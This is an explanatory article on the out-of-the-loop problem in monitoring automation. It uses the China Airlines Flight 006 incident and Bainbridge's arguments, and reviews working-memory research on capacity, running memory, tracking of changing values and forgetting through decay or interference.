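# Working memory, chunking and the out-of-the-loop problem in monitoring automation

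## What is the out-of-the-loop problem?

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they have been watching an automated system instead of doing the task themselves. They tend to notice its failures later and take over from it less well. The "loop" is the control loop of reading a machine's state, acting on the machine, and reading the result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked at the problem mostly in aircraft and industrial plants, and more recently in cars that drive themselves part of the time. One explanation is that people can hold only a little information in mind at once and lose it quickly when they stop using it. Other explanations are wandering attention and skills lost through lack of practice. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, since a better display would not restore a pilot's lost flying skills.

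China Airlines Flight 006 is a well-documented case of the problem. On February 19, 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, when the outermost engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later it flamed out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the uneven thrust pulled the plane to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. It could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees and could not use the rudder, which pilots learn to use when an engine fails. The wheel reached its limit a minute after the flameout. The plane then rolled to the right, slowly at first, and within 67 seconds its right wing was 64 degrees down.

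The captain was watching the airspeed fall, and he switched off the autopilot because he wanted to lower the nose faster than the autopilot was lowering it. The plane rolled all the way over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he steadied it at 9,500 feet. Everyone on board survived, but two people were seriously injured.

When the captain took the controls, he needed to know how steeply the plane was banking, in which direction, and how fast the bank was increasing. He needed to know that the autopilot had been holding the wheel hard to the left, because the plane would lose that correction if the wheel returned to center. He also needed to know which engine had failed, that a dead engine on the right pulls the plane right, that left rudder would counter that pull, and how much speed he had left.

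Some of this was on the instruments in front of him. The rule about the rudder had to come from long-term memory, which stores what a person has learned. To judge how fast the bank was growing, he would have had to compare the current reading with an earlier one in working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can use at one moment. The two kinds of memory work together. Low thrust on engine four, a warning light for generator four and a pull to the right are three separate facts to a novice. An experienced 747 pilot can hold them as one fact, that engine four is out. Psychologists call this a chunk, a group of items that a person stores as one because long-term memory already links them.

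Human factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is going on. Mica Endsley, who first defined it formally in 1988, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. On Flight 006, the first level would have been seeing that the wheel had turned to the left. The second would have been understanding that the autopilot was using the wheel to make up for the dead engine, and the third, foreseeing that the autopilot would reach the limit of how far it could turn the wheel.

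Up to that moment, the captain had been a monitor, a person who watches an automated system and has to step in when it goes wrong. How much a monitor has left to do depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the perceiving, deciding and acting the machine does. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, count a system as more automated when the machine takes over later stages of a task, and also when it does more of the work within a stage. A warning light that reports low oil pressure has a low degree of automation. The autopilot on Flight 006 had a much higher one, since it sensed the plane's drift, worked out a correction and made it.

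### Bainbridge's argument

Two years before Flight 006, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers build this kind of trouble into a system when they automate it. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, but also took examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to replace the operator with automation. The operator is left with the jobs the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting. These jobs include checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

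Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process from one setting to another, they make very few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge says that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, such an operator also has trouble telling whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large. And since operators mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

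Taking over from the automation also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, because nobody can write a procedure for every fault and the operator may have to invent a response. Bainbridge gives two reasons why operators who only monitor will have too little of this knowledge. People retrieve knowledge from long-term memory more easily the more often they use it, and they acquire this kind by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace that experience. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would lack them.

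The last requirement is an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who run the process by hand maintain this picture, their skill and their knowledge as they work, but those who only monitor it get no practice at controlling it, have little reason to recall how it works, and make none of the decisions that would build the picture. Bainbridge doubted that people could even monitor properly, since she thought attention to an uneventful display gives out after about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not fix this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it was installed because it decides faster and takes more into account. She summed up the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone in active control could do.

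The argument is persuasive, but it is mostly reasoning, and the evidence for it is uneven. Bainbridge cites several studies for the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but none for the claim that manual skill fades with disuse. The comparisons she reports between manual and automatic control had mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that overall control was better by hand when there was a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the plane were abnormal, but planning more when the plane itself had an emergency. Apparently, handing over the controls can sometimes free a person to think.

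### Working storage

Bainbridge called the up-to-date picture "working storage." It holds the results of thinking about the data, which are predictions about what the process will do and decisions about what to do when it does. She did not mean the short-term store that people use to hold a telephone number while they dial, since the number is raw data that they only have to repeat.

The idea came out of a study of steelmaking that Bainbridge described in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974). Experienced operators and university students ran a simulated steelworks in which five furnaces shared a fixed allowance of electricity for each half hour. Each furnace's power use varied greatly from stage to stage. People made only nine or ten control actions an hour, too few to show how they were deciding, so she had them think aloud and analyzed what they said.

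If the furnaces are drawing too much power, an operator who knows only that would cut the supply to one of them, but an operator who has already worked out that a furnace is about to finish a stage that uses a lot of power can leave the supply alone, because the drop will make up for the excess. The experienced operators kept two predictions ready, one about the next event that would change power use and one about the next action to take. They often relied on what they remembered instead of reading the panel again. Beginners made no predictions at first and only reacted to errors.

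Working storage could also go out of date. An operator might plan a cut for when a certain furnace changed stage. If another furnace changed first and made the cut unnecessary, an operator who had not redone the prediction might make the cut anyway. So even people in active control have to keep updating their working storage.

Air traffic controllers show how much such a picture can hold. In a later chapter, *Processes underlying human performance* (1998), Bainbridge describes a study in which André Bisseret asked controllers, after an hour of work, what they remembered about their aircraft. The experienced ones recalled 33 items on average. She compares this with laboratory findings that people can hold about seven chunks from a fixed list, and can keep track of two items when arbitrary values keep changing. The comparison is loose because the controllers remembered aircraft in twos and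 threes, by their relation to each other (for example, two at the same level, with one ten minutes behind), so the 33 items formed fewer than 33 chunks. Still, they plainly had far more information available than a person repeating numbers would.

Jean-Claude Sperandio found that air traffic controllers recalled more about aircraft in conflict, meaning those that might come too close to another, than about the rest. They recalled most about aircraft for which they had chosen an action but not yet carried it out. This fits the idea that controllers build their mental picture of the traffic by making decisions. It doesn't show that watching fails to build one, since none of these controllers were only watching.

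Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the 1998 chapter she used the same range to estimate how long someone taking over from automation may need before making well-informed decisions. The observation only weakly supports that estimate, because operators arriving for a shift start with no picture of the process, while a monitor has at least been in the room, and the time people allow themselves is not necessarily the time they need. The range does suggest that the picture can take minutes to build, at least in slow and complicated plants.

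The operator's mental picture of the process would make no difference in some failures. Bainbridge says that if a process goes wrong within a few seconds and without warning, an operator in full control would be no better prepared than one monitoring the automation, and only an automatic response will work. Working storage can therefore explain poor takeovers only when the recent past gives some clue to what is happening now.

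### Out of which loop?

A person described as "out of the loop" may be outside the control loop, meaning they are not operating the machine, or outside the information loop, meaning they do not know what it is doing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction while criticizing the phrase "human in the loop" as a label for AI decision systems. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to the machinery. When a colleague keeps someone "in the loop," that person receives information, but usually nobody expects them to act on it.

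Researchers have not used the term "out of the loop" consistently. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class all monitoring as out-of-the-loop performance, however attentive the monitor is. Merat and colleagues (2019), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" Concept in Automated Driving*, distinguish between being in, on and out of the loop, according to whether the driver is physically controlling the car and how closely the driver is monitoring the situation. They describe a driver who has let go of the wheel but is watching the road properly as "on" the loop.

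The captain of Flight 006 was outside the control loop for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, from the first sign of engine trouble until he switched the autopilot off. He was only partly outside the information loop, because he knew about the engine and followed the airspeed closely but did not know how far the plane had rolled. The NTSB thought the two were connected, because if he had been flying by hand, he would have had to hold the wheel to one side himself and would probably have noticed how much correction the plane needed.

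In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task to test whether leaving the control loop tends to push people out of the information loop. They concluded that it does, though their study is only part of the evidence.

### Five candidate causes

At least five different things could make a person monitoring automation slow or clumsy at taking over. They are easy to confuse because the result looks much the same, but each should leave distinct evidence.

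- Too little capacity. The monitor looks at everything, but there is more to keep track of than working memory can hold. Performance should then get worse as the number of changing values goes up.
- Forgetting. The monitor took in a reading and has since lost it. The time since the last look, and whatever the monitor did in between, should make the difference.
- Passive processing. The monitor reads the values, and may even remember them, but never works out what they mean because no decision depends on it. Such a person could report the readings correctly and still misjudge what was about to happen.
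- Lapses of attention. The monitor did not look, or looked without taking anything in. Tiredness and boredom can do this, and so can trust. Onnasch and colleagues note that operators sometimes rely on automation too much after a long run without failures.
- Lost skill. The monitor knows what is happening and cannot do what it calls for. This should depend on how much practice the person has had over months or years, and hardly at all on the last few minutes.

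Flight 006 looks most like a lapse of attention. The instrument that showed the bank was right next to the airspeed indicator, but according to the NTSB, the captain did not take in what it showed until he switched the autopilot off, so the bank angle cannot have faded from his memory before then. The investigators considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but decided that distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot explained his actions better. Lost skill is harder to rule out. He had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training but had never had one in the air.

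More than one cause can affect the same takeover, and one can make another worse. Bainbridge points out that an operator with faded manual skills has to make extra corrections to undo the effects of clumsy ones. This adds to the workload while the operator is still trying to work out what has gone wrong.

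## How many changing values can a person keep track of?

The best-known estimate of working memory capacity is seven items, from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Many researchers now favor three to five chunks, and people seem able to track about three values when those values keep changing. The estimates fell mainly because later tasks gave people fewer ways to aid their memory.

### From seven to four

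Miller noticed that two different limits were about the same. People who hear a single tone and have to identify its pitch can distinguish about six or seven pitches. People who repeat a list immediately after hearing it can recall about seven chunks. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, describe Miller as cautious about whether the match was more than a coincidence.

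In the usual test of memory span, people repeat a list. They can rehearse the items, which means repeating them silently to keep them in memory. They can also group items, for example by storing the digits 1, 9, 8 and 5 as a year. People reach a span of seven with help from inner speech and long-term memory, so it doesn't show that they can hold seven separate items at once.

In 2001, Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments, concentrating on those that made rehearsal and grouping difficult, and concluded that adults hold about four chunks on average. In one such task, a person sees several colored squares for a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to name or group them. After a blank screen, the squares reappear, and the person has to say whether a marked square has changed color.

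Cowan's estimate of capacity from this task takes only a short calculation. Suppose a person holds k of the N squares in mind. The marked square will be one of those k on a fraction k/N of the trials, and the person gets these right. On the other trials the person guesses. Add the proportion of changes the person catches (hits) to the proportion of unchanged squares the person correctly calls unchanged (correct rejections), and subtract one. The guesses cancel out and leave k/N, so

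k = N × (hits + correct rejections − 1)

If someone sees eight squares, catches 70% of the changes and is right about 75% of the unchanged squares, their estimated capacity is 8 × (0.70 + 0.75 − 1), or 3.6 squares. Young adults often score between three and four, though averages have exceeded five in a few experiments, including some of Cowan's.

*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) describes two studies by Chen and Cowan in which people learned pairs of words until each pair worked as a chunk, then tried to remember lists of pairs or of single words. When people could rehearse and had to recall everything in exact order, they did about as well with four pairs as with eight single words, which suggests a limit of eight words. When the experimenters blocked silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or two.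 The likely reason is that a pair takes longer to repeat than a single word, so people can rehearse only a certain number of words, and without rehearsal only the limit on chunks remains.

Extra viewing time has a similar effect. Morra and colleagues showed people the colored squares for either 120 milliseconds or five seconds, and estimated capacity was higher after five seconds. They think people used the extra time to recode or group the squares.

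Morra and colleagues also tested people on a task preferred by researchers who put capacity at seven. In this task, a person learns to press a different key for each of nine visual features and then sees a figure that combines several. Measured capacity was about one unit higher than with briefly shown squares. Juan Pascual-Leone had argued that Cowan's figure was too low because Cowan counted only the facts a person holds and left out the mental operations. Morra and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that people doing the squares task spend one unit of capacity on the procedure. If that is right, a person monitoring automation who has to remember what to check next has less room for readings than the total capacity suggests.

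### Items, groups and shared resources

Grouping raises the number of items a person can recall, but the groups take up capacity too. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan tested the limits on both items and groups by showing 61 people a set of three items, such as colors, one after another. Some trials ended there, and others continued with more sets, usually of another type (shapes, locations on a grid, or characters such as # and &), with a 1.5-second pause between sets. People then rebuilt every set in order, starting with the first.

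| What followed the first set of three | Recalled from the first set | Recalled from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.60 | – |
| One item | 2.44 | 0.82 of 1 |
| Three items in one set | 2.24 | 1.62 of 3 |
| Three items in three sets | 2.08 | 2.04 of 3 |
| Nine items in three sets | 1.54 | 3.07 of 9 |

Memory for the first set got worse as the number of items rose. It also got slightly worse when the same number of items was split into more sets. People recalled 2.24 items from the first set when the other three items formed one set, and 2.08 when they formed three. To explain this, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan propose that a person can store a newly formed group in an easily reached part of long-term memory and hold only a pointer to it in working memory, and that each pointer takes up room regardless of how many items are in the group.

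The effect of the number of groups was small and depended on the pauses. It also appeared in a second experiment with the same pauses, but not in a third without them, where memory for the first set depended only on the number of items. It was also missing from a fourth experiment, which had no pauses and always used six items. There, people remembered the first set better when its items came in a row than when items from other sets came between them. An operator scanning a panel seldom gets a pause after each cluster of instruments, so the limit on items is probably more important, at least for operators who have not already learned which readings belong together. Even with pauses and 12 items to choose from, people recalled only about 4.6 in total.

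These estimates treat working memory as a set of slots, each holding one chunk or none. Ma, Husain and Bays have proposed instead that people divide one limited resource among everything they are trying to remember. On their view, every memory becomes less exact as more items are added, but a person doesn't have to forget anything when a fifth item arrives.

Cowan's formula cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that memory has slots. A person who remembers all eight squares vaguely and mixes up a few colors could get the same score as one who remembers four perfectly and guesses the rest. The capacity estimate also depends on the model. Van den Berg, Awh and Ma compared several mathematical models of working memory, and capacity was 6.4 in the one that fitted best.

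The two theories predict different mistakes by people monitoring automation. Someone trying to remember the altitudes of six aircraft would know nothing about two of them if working memory has four slots, but would have a rough idea of all six if working memory is a shared resource. A rough idea could be enough to notice that an aircraft has dropped 5,000 feet, but not that it is 300 feet too low.

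### When new values replace old ones

A person monitoring automation has to remember readings that go out of date, whereas every item in a memory span test still counts when the person answers. When a new reading arrives, the person monitoring has to link it to the right variable and avoid confusing it with the old one, while remembering the values that have not changed. Psychologists call memory for the latest values in a stream like this "running memory".

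In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) concluded from the laboratory evidence that running memory holds no more than three items. In the most relevant experiments, a series of lights turned on and off, and people had to indicate the light that was on, the one before it, or the one before that. Several experimenters all found that people could hardly do this task when they had to go two lights back. Going two lights back also put a very heavy load on people who were performing a tracking task at the same time.

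Moray also cites a study by Baker in which people used only the last three events in a sequence to predict the next. That is weaker evidence for a memory limit, because people may have remembered older events but thought them irrelevant.

Three items are too few for some monitoring tasks. Readings fluctuate, so a monitor should combine several observations to judge whether a value has really shifted. Moray cites a calculation by Taylor that the quality of such decisions falls rapidly with fewer than eight observations and hardly improves with more. Monitors also have to remember when they last checked each instrument, and where they were in their round of checks if an alarm interrupts it.

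Jahanshahi, Saleem and colleagues (2009) found a slightly higher figure in *A Preliminary Investigation of the Running Digit Span*, where people could recall about the last four digits of a sequence. The difference may be partly because digits are easy to rehearse.

Updating also takes effort. *The Time Course of Updating in Running Span* describes two experiments in which people had to recall the last four items of a list while responding to a second task. When items came slowly, responses to the second task were most delayed about one second after each of the later items appeared, and the delay was larger than in ordinary list recall. When items came faster than one per second, most people gave up updating and just listened. Most gauges change slowly enough for a person monitoring them to update properly, but each update still uses attention that another task may need.

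### Keeping track of several variables

Running memory tests use a single stream, but a person monitoring automation usually follows several variables that change at different times. In 1960, Yntema and Mueser introduced a test of this. They told people the current value of one variable after another and interrupted to ask for the current value of one of them. *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (Schoppek, 2000) reports that people in their study did better when they followed many different attributes of one object than when they followed the same attribute of many objects. A hospital equivalent would be remembering one patient's temperature, room and diet rather than three patients' temperatures.

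In *Keeping Track of Several Things at Once* (1963), Yntema summarized a series of such experiments and drew three rules for presenting information to an operator:

- Each variable should have its own set of possible values, which no other variable shares.
- A few variables with many possible values are better than many variables with few.
- A variable should not change more often than it has to.

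By the second rule, two dials with 20 settings each should be easier to follow than 20 on-off switches. Yntema added that people have little capacity for random information, and that a regular pattern in one variable's changes over time does not help them much. Orderly relations among the current values of different variables can help a great deal, although Yntema had tested only extreme cases. This fits the way Bisseret's air traffic controllers remembered their aircraft.

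Psychologists still use the method to measure how well people update working memory. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* describes a version in which people see 15 to 25 words and have to remember the latest word in each of two to five categories, such as animals or metals. The task follows Yntema's first rule because words from different categories are hard to confuse, so it is probably easier than following several similar gauges.

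In *Multiprocess Models for Memory with Applications to a Continuous Presentation Task* (Atkinson, Brelsford and Shiffrin, 1967), nine students had to remember which letter currently went with each of four, six or eight two-digit numbers. Every 11 seconds, they had to give the letter for one number and then saw that number paired with a new letter. They were right 54.8% of the time with four numbers, 47.2% with six and 42.1% with eight. Multiplying each percentage by the number of pairs shows that they knew about 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 current letters on average, even though they had practiced for about ten daily sessions.

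Atkinson and colleagues reproduced these scores almost exactly with a model in which a person rehearses only two pairs at a time. The person always gets a pair right while rehearsing it. After that, the answer must come from long-term memory, and the chance of finding it depends on how long the person rehearsed the pair and how long ago. A new letter for a number the person is already rehearsing replaces the old letter, but a new letter for any other number may push out a pair the person still needs. On this account, having more variables hurts performance because more of the updates are for variables the person isn't rehearsing.

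### Venturino's fire engines

Yntema and Mueser's comparison did not show what caused the difference. People who followed one attribute of many objects had to deal with similar values, but they also had more objects to remember. Michael Venturino separated these two factors in a 1997 experiment that Schoppek describes in detail.

Venturino asked 100 people to keep track of changing facts about fire engines, such as the number of firefighters on a tanker. There were six engines and six attributes, and each attribute had six possible values. A new value appeared every seven seconds. After every five to seven updates, Venturino asked for the current value of one fact. Each block had 75 to 105 updates and 15 questions.

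Every participant did the task with two, four and six values to remember, but Venturino divided them into four groups:

- many engines, with a different attribute for each
- many engines, with the same attribute for all
- one engine with several attributes
- one engine with a single attribute

An engine can have only one current number of firefighters, so the people given a single attribute had to remember its last two, four or six values instead, which is a running memory task.

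Similar values were the main problem. Whether people followed the same attribute or different ones accounted for 15% of the variation in their scores, while the number of engines accounted for only 1%. Having more values to remember also lowered the scores, and lowered them much more when the values belonged to the same attribute. Practice may have hidden some of this drop, because people did the two-value block first and the harder blocks two days later.

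When people were wrong, they gave the previous value 44% of the time. They also gave it faster than other wrong answers (4.58 seconds on average, compared with 5.30). This suggests that many of them remembered the previous value and mistook it for the current one.

The previous value made up 44% of errors, roughly twice the 20% expected if people had picked at random from the five wrong values. Atkinson and colleagues found that only about 7% of errors were the previous letter, but with 25 wrong letters to choose from, chance would give 4%. Relative to chance, the two results are fairly close. On a real panel, old values are likely to cause the most trouble when a variable has only a few possible states, such as the modes of an autopilot.

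### Schoppek's model

Venturino thought people might have a separate, smaller capacity for changing information. Schoppek used a three-step model to try to show that ordinary assumptions about memory could explain the results.

The first step is to work out which memories are still worth having. Suppose there are n variables and each update changes one of them at random. A value then survives any given update with probability 1 − 1/n. If its lag is the number of steps since it appeared, counting the latest update as 1, the chance that it is still current is

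(1 − 1/n)^(lag − 1)

With four variables, a value from four steps ago has been followed by three updates, each with a 0.75 chance of changing a different variable, so the chance that it is still current is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.42. With two variables the chance would be only 0.13, and with six it would be 0.58. A person tracking more variables therefore has to rely on older memories. On average, the current values are two updates old with two variables and six updates old with six, which is 14 and 42 seconds in Venturino's experiment.

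The second step gives the chance that a person can retrieve a memory of a given age. Schoppek took the formula from ACT-R, a general theory of how the mind works that researchers run as a computer program. The odds of retrieval are 2 × (number of rehearsals) / √(age in seconds). The formula fitted the results best with 12 rehearsals. A value from four steps ago is 28 seconds old, so the odds are 24/√28, or about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. For the latest value, seven seconds old, the probability is 0.90.

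The third step adds interference, the loss of a memory because other, usually similar, information competes with it. If all the values belong to the same attribute, Schoppek multiplies the chance of retrieval by 1/n + c, where n is the number of values and c is a constant. The best setting for c was 0.5, which makes the multiplier 1 for two values, 0.75 for four and 0.67 for six. With four similar values, the chance of retrieving the 28-second-old value falls from 0.82 to 0.61. If the values belong to different attributes, the model has no interference.

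To predict the overall score, Schoppek multiplied the chance that each past value was still current by the chance of retrieving it, added up the results and divided by n. For people following many engines, the equations give roughly these percentages of correct answers:

| Values to remember | Different attributes | Same attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 87% |
| 4 | 83% | 63% |
| 6 | 81% | 54% |

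A person trying to remember six values should know nearly five of them if they are different kinds of thing, but only a little over three if they are all the same kind. The figure of about three for changing values therefore seems to depend on how alike the values are. It applies better to following six similar temperatures than to following altitude, fuel and heading.

The model matched Venturino's results fairly well, even though Schoppek adjusted only two parameters to fit them. It explained 89% of the variation among the 12 average scores (four groups, each tested with three different numbers of values), with a typical error of seven percentage points. For the groups with many engines, it explained 97%, with a typical error of four points.

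Interference accounts for most of the model's success. When Schoppek removed the effect of a memory's age and gave every memory the same 85% chance of retrieval, the model still explained 77% of the variation, and the typical error rose only from seven points to eight. The experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of new information, because updates came at a fixed rate, so older values had always been followed by more updates.

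The 12 rehearsals are hard to believe, because they would mean repeating each new value about every 0.6 seconds until the next one arrived, with no time to go over the others. Schoppek thinks the number is too high because the model leaves out cues, such as the name of the attribute, that would make a memory easier to find. The model also predicts scores that are too low when people have only two values to remember. Schoppek suggests that people may hold one or two recent values in some special way, which would fit Atkinson and colleagues' finding that people seemed to rehearse two pairs at a time.

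A more serious problem is that only current values interfere with each other in the model. Schoppek considered letting outdated values compete as well, but this made the wrong prediction. When the attributes are different, a person with two variables has recently seen more values of each one than a person with six, and so should suffer more interference. In fact, people did better with two. Yet 44% of the errors were outdated values. The model predicts how often people are right but not which wrong answers they give, and Schoppek left open what happens to old values in memory.

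An experiment by Hess, Detweiler and Ellis (1999) suggests that similar values don't have to interfere with each other if each has its own place. People tracked the same attribute of many objects, which is usually the hard case, but each value always appeared in the same position. According to Schoppek, this removed the interference. Conventional panels have this advantage because every dial stays where it is. A screen that shows different variables in the same place lacks it, and Moray was already worried about such screens in 1980.

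The people in all these experiments also saw each value only once, whereas someone monitoring a panel can look back at a reading they have forgotten, as long as it is still on display and they realize they need to. The small capacity of working memory should therefore matter most when the person is too busy to look again, has to compare a reading with an earlier one that is no longer on display, or remembers an old value and believes it is current.

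## Why does unrehearsed information fade, and how often must a monitor look again?

A monitor who looks away from a reading has to remember it, and people can lose most of what they have just seen or heard within 15 to 20 seconds if other work keeps them from rehearsing it. Psychologists still disagree about whether memories fade with time or other information interferes with them. Either way, the monitor has to keep rechecking the instruments, and a large panel may have more of them than anyone can revisit before the earlier readings fade.

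### Forgetting three letters

In *Some Tests of the Decay Theory of Immediate Memory* (1958), Brown proposed that a memory starts to decay as soon as it forms, and that rehearsal counteracts the decay. To test this, Brown had ten students read out between one and four pairs of consonants and write them down about five seconds later. If the students spent the five seconds reading out digits, they made errors whenever they had more than one pair to remember. They did much better when the five seconds were empty.

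Peterson and Peterson (1959), in *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items*, tracked the loss over a longer period. An experimenter spelled out three consonants, such as CHJ, and then said a number, such as 506. The student counted backward from the number by threes or fours, in time with a metronome, until a light signaled time for recall. The 24 students recalled the letters correctly about two-thirds of the time after three or six seconds, but only 11% of the time after 15 or 18 seconds.

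In a second experiment, some students repeated the letters aloud before they started counting. After 18 seconds of counting, they recalled 34% of the items they had repeated for three seconds, but only 14% of those they had not repeated. A monitor who pauses on a reading should therefore remember it longer than one who only glances at it.

In 1962, Keppel and Underwood showed that much of the loss came from interference by earlier trials. In one of their experiments, recall at long delays fell from 99% on the first trial to 58% by the third. The Petersons had looked for such an effect and found none, but they compared blocks of 12 trials. According to *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?*, this kind of interference builds up over the first four or five trials with similar material, so most of the change would have happened within the Petersons'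 first block.

Loftus and Patterson (1975), in *Components of Short-Term Proactive Interference*, tested how earlier trials affect recall on later ones. They gave people three words from one category, such as metals, and then had them read out digits for 15 seconds. Recall fell from 88% on the first trial to 70% on the second and 61% on the third. On some trials the experimenters didn't ask for the words, but they gave a surprise test on all the words at the end of the session. People recalled 30% of the unasked words from first trials, 30% from second trials and 28% from third trials. They had stored the later words about as well as the earlier ones, so recall on later trials must have fallen because they had trouble finding the right words.

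It is less clear how much people forget when there are no earlier trials. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) describe Keppel and Underwood as finding little or no forgetting on the first trial. But *Short Term Forgetting in the Absence of Proactive Interference* reports two experiments in which people who took only one test still forgot a significant amount, though less than people who took many.

An operator who checks the same gauge every few minutes has already seen dozens of readings that resemble the current one. Mercer (2025), in *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory*, found that people often mistook an item from the previous trial for one from the current trial, especially when the items were meaningless non-words that recurred. Gauge readings are probably more like these non-words than ordinary words, since the same few numbers recur and mean little out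 of context.

### Decay or interference?

Brown thought the digits hurt recall mainly by preventing rehearsal, which left the consonants to decay. In support of this, a filler task with more consonants hurt recall only slightly more than one with digits, although consonants are much easier to confuse with each other than with digits. The Petersons likewise chose numbers as filler because they are unlike letters. Berman and colleagues object that counting backward is a memory task too. A person has to hold a number such as 743 in mind to subtract three from it, and there is evidence that even dissimilar verbal material can interfere.

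The best-developed modern version of the decay theory is the time-based resource-sharing account, which Pierre Barrouillet and colleagues proposed. It assumes that memories fade whenever a person's attention is on something else, and that the person can restore them by briefly turning attention back to them, without repeating anything silently. How much someone forgets then depends on how much of the time the other task takes up:

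load = (number of distracting steps × time each step takes) / time available

Suppose an operator has to acknowledge four alarms in ten seconds, and each takes two seconds. The load is 0.8, which leaves two seconds for refreshing the readings in memory. If the same four alarms arrive over 20 seconds, the load is 0.4 and the operator should remember more, even though the delay is twice as long.

On this account, eight alarms over 20 seconds should do more damage than four over ten, even though the load is 0.8 in both cases. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* (Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2012) explains that this became clear when Oberauer and Lewandowsky wrote the account as a computer program. At high loads, each pause is too short to undo the fading that came before it, so the damage accumulates with every step.

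Interference theorists think time alone doesn't cause forgetting. In their main model, SOB, a person links each item to its position in the list, and because neighboring positions share features, new items partly overwrite old ones. Ecker and Lewandowsky report that SOB matched the results of many experiments at least as well as the time-based program, and that two other decay models overestimated the effect of delays and underestimated the effect of distracting items. Lewandowsky helped develop both SOB and the time-based program.

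An experiment with color words is hard for both sides to explain. In *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory*, Norris, Hall and colleagues (2018) had 54 people listen to four consonants, then name the ink colors of words on a screen before writing the letters down. One group saw color words in matching ink, and a second saw them in conflicting ink, such as GREEN in red, which makes the ink color harder to name (the Stroop effect). A third group named matching colors at a faster pace.

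In pilot work, the fastest reliable pace was about one word every 500 milliseconds for matching colors and one every 750 for conflicting ones. Treating those as the time each word takes gives a rough load for each group:

| Filler task | Words in 12 seconds | Approximate load | Letters recalled after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colors, slower pace | 15 | 0.63 | 55% |
| Matching colors, faster pace | 23 | 0.96 | 38% |
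| Conflicting colors, slower pace | 15 | 0.94 | 33.5% |

People who named conflicting colors recalled 61% as much as people who named matching colors at the same pace. Interference doesn't easily explain this difference, because both groups saw the same words and inks and said the same color names. The group that named 23 colors also remembered at least as much as the group that named 15 conflicting ones. Simple decay doesn't explain the results either, because all three tasks should have prevented silent repetition equally well.

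The load ratio puts the groups in roughly the right order, but Norris and colleagues doubt that it explains the amount of forgetting. Earlier work estimated that refreshing an item takes about 50 milliseconds, so people naming matching colors at the slower pace could have refreshed all four letters in the quarter of a second left after each word. They should have forgotten almost nothing, yet their recall fell from 87% to 55%. This objection depends heavily on the 50-millisecond estimate. Lemaire and Portrat's (2018) *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* uses 80 milliseconds, which would leave time to refresh only three letters.

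Their own model includes both causes. While a person deals with a distraction, all the links between items and positions decay, and the distraction also alters the features it shares with the latest item. Free time lets the person repair both kinds of damage.

Evidence also suggests that time and competition between remembered items act together. Pertzov, Manohar and Husain (2016), in *Rapid Forgetting Results From Competition Over Time Between Items*, showed ten people between one and six colored bars and asked them, up to three seconds later, to reproduce the angle of one. Memory for a single bar hardly changed over that time. With more bars, errors grew with time, and the more bars there were, the faster they grew. When people had six bars to remember and waited more than a second, they gave the angle of the wrong bar 19% of the time, about twice as often as they guessed at random. If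 the same happens with gauges, an operator may remember a reading correctly but attach it to the wrong instrument.

### What the dispute changes for a monitor

Whether unrehearsed information fades through decay or interference makes little difference on a busy watch, because demanding work both takes up time and brings in new information. A monitor should therefore not trust a remembered reading after an interruption. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) still attributes the loss to "decay and/or interference" and says that unrehearsed information lasts 15 to 20 seconds.

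The theories' predictions differ more for quiet periods. An operator who read a pressure gauge 20 seconds ago and has since been daydreaming may have lost the reading if time alone erases memories, but should still remember it if only other information does. The theories also imply different remedies. Spreading alarms out gives a monitor time to refresh memories, while making readings look less alike reduces interference.

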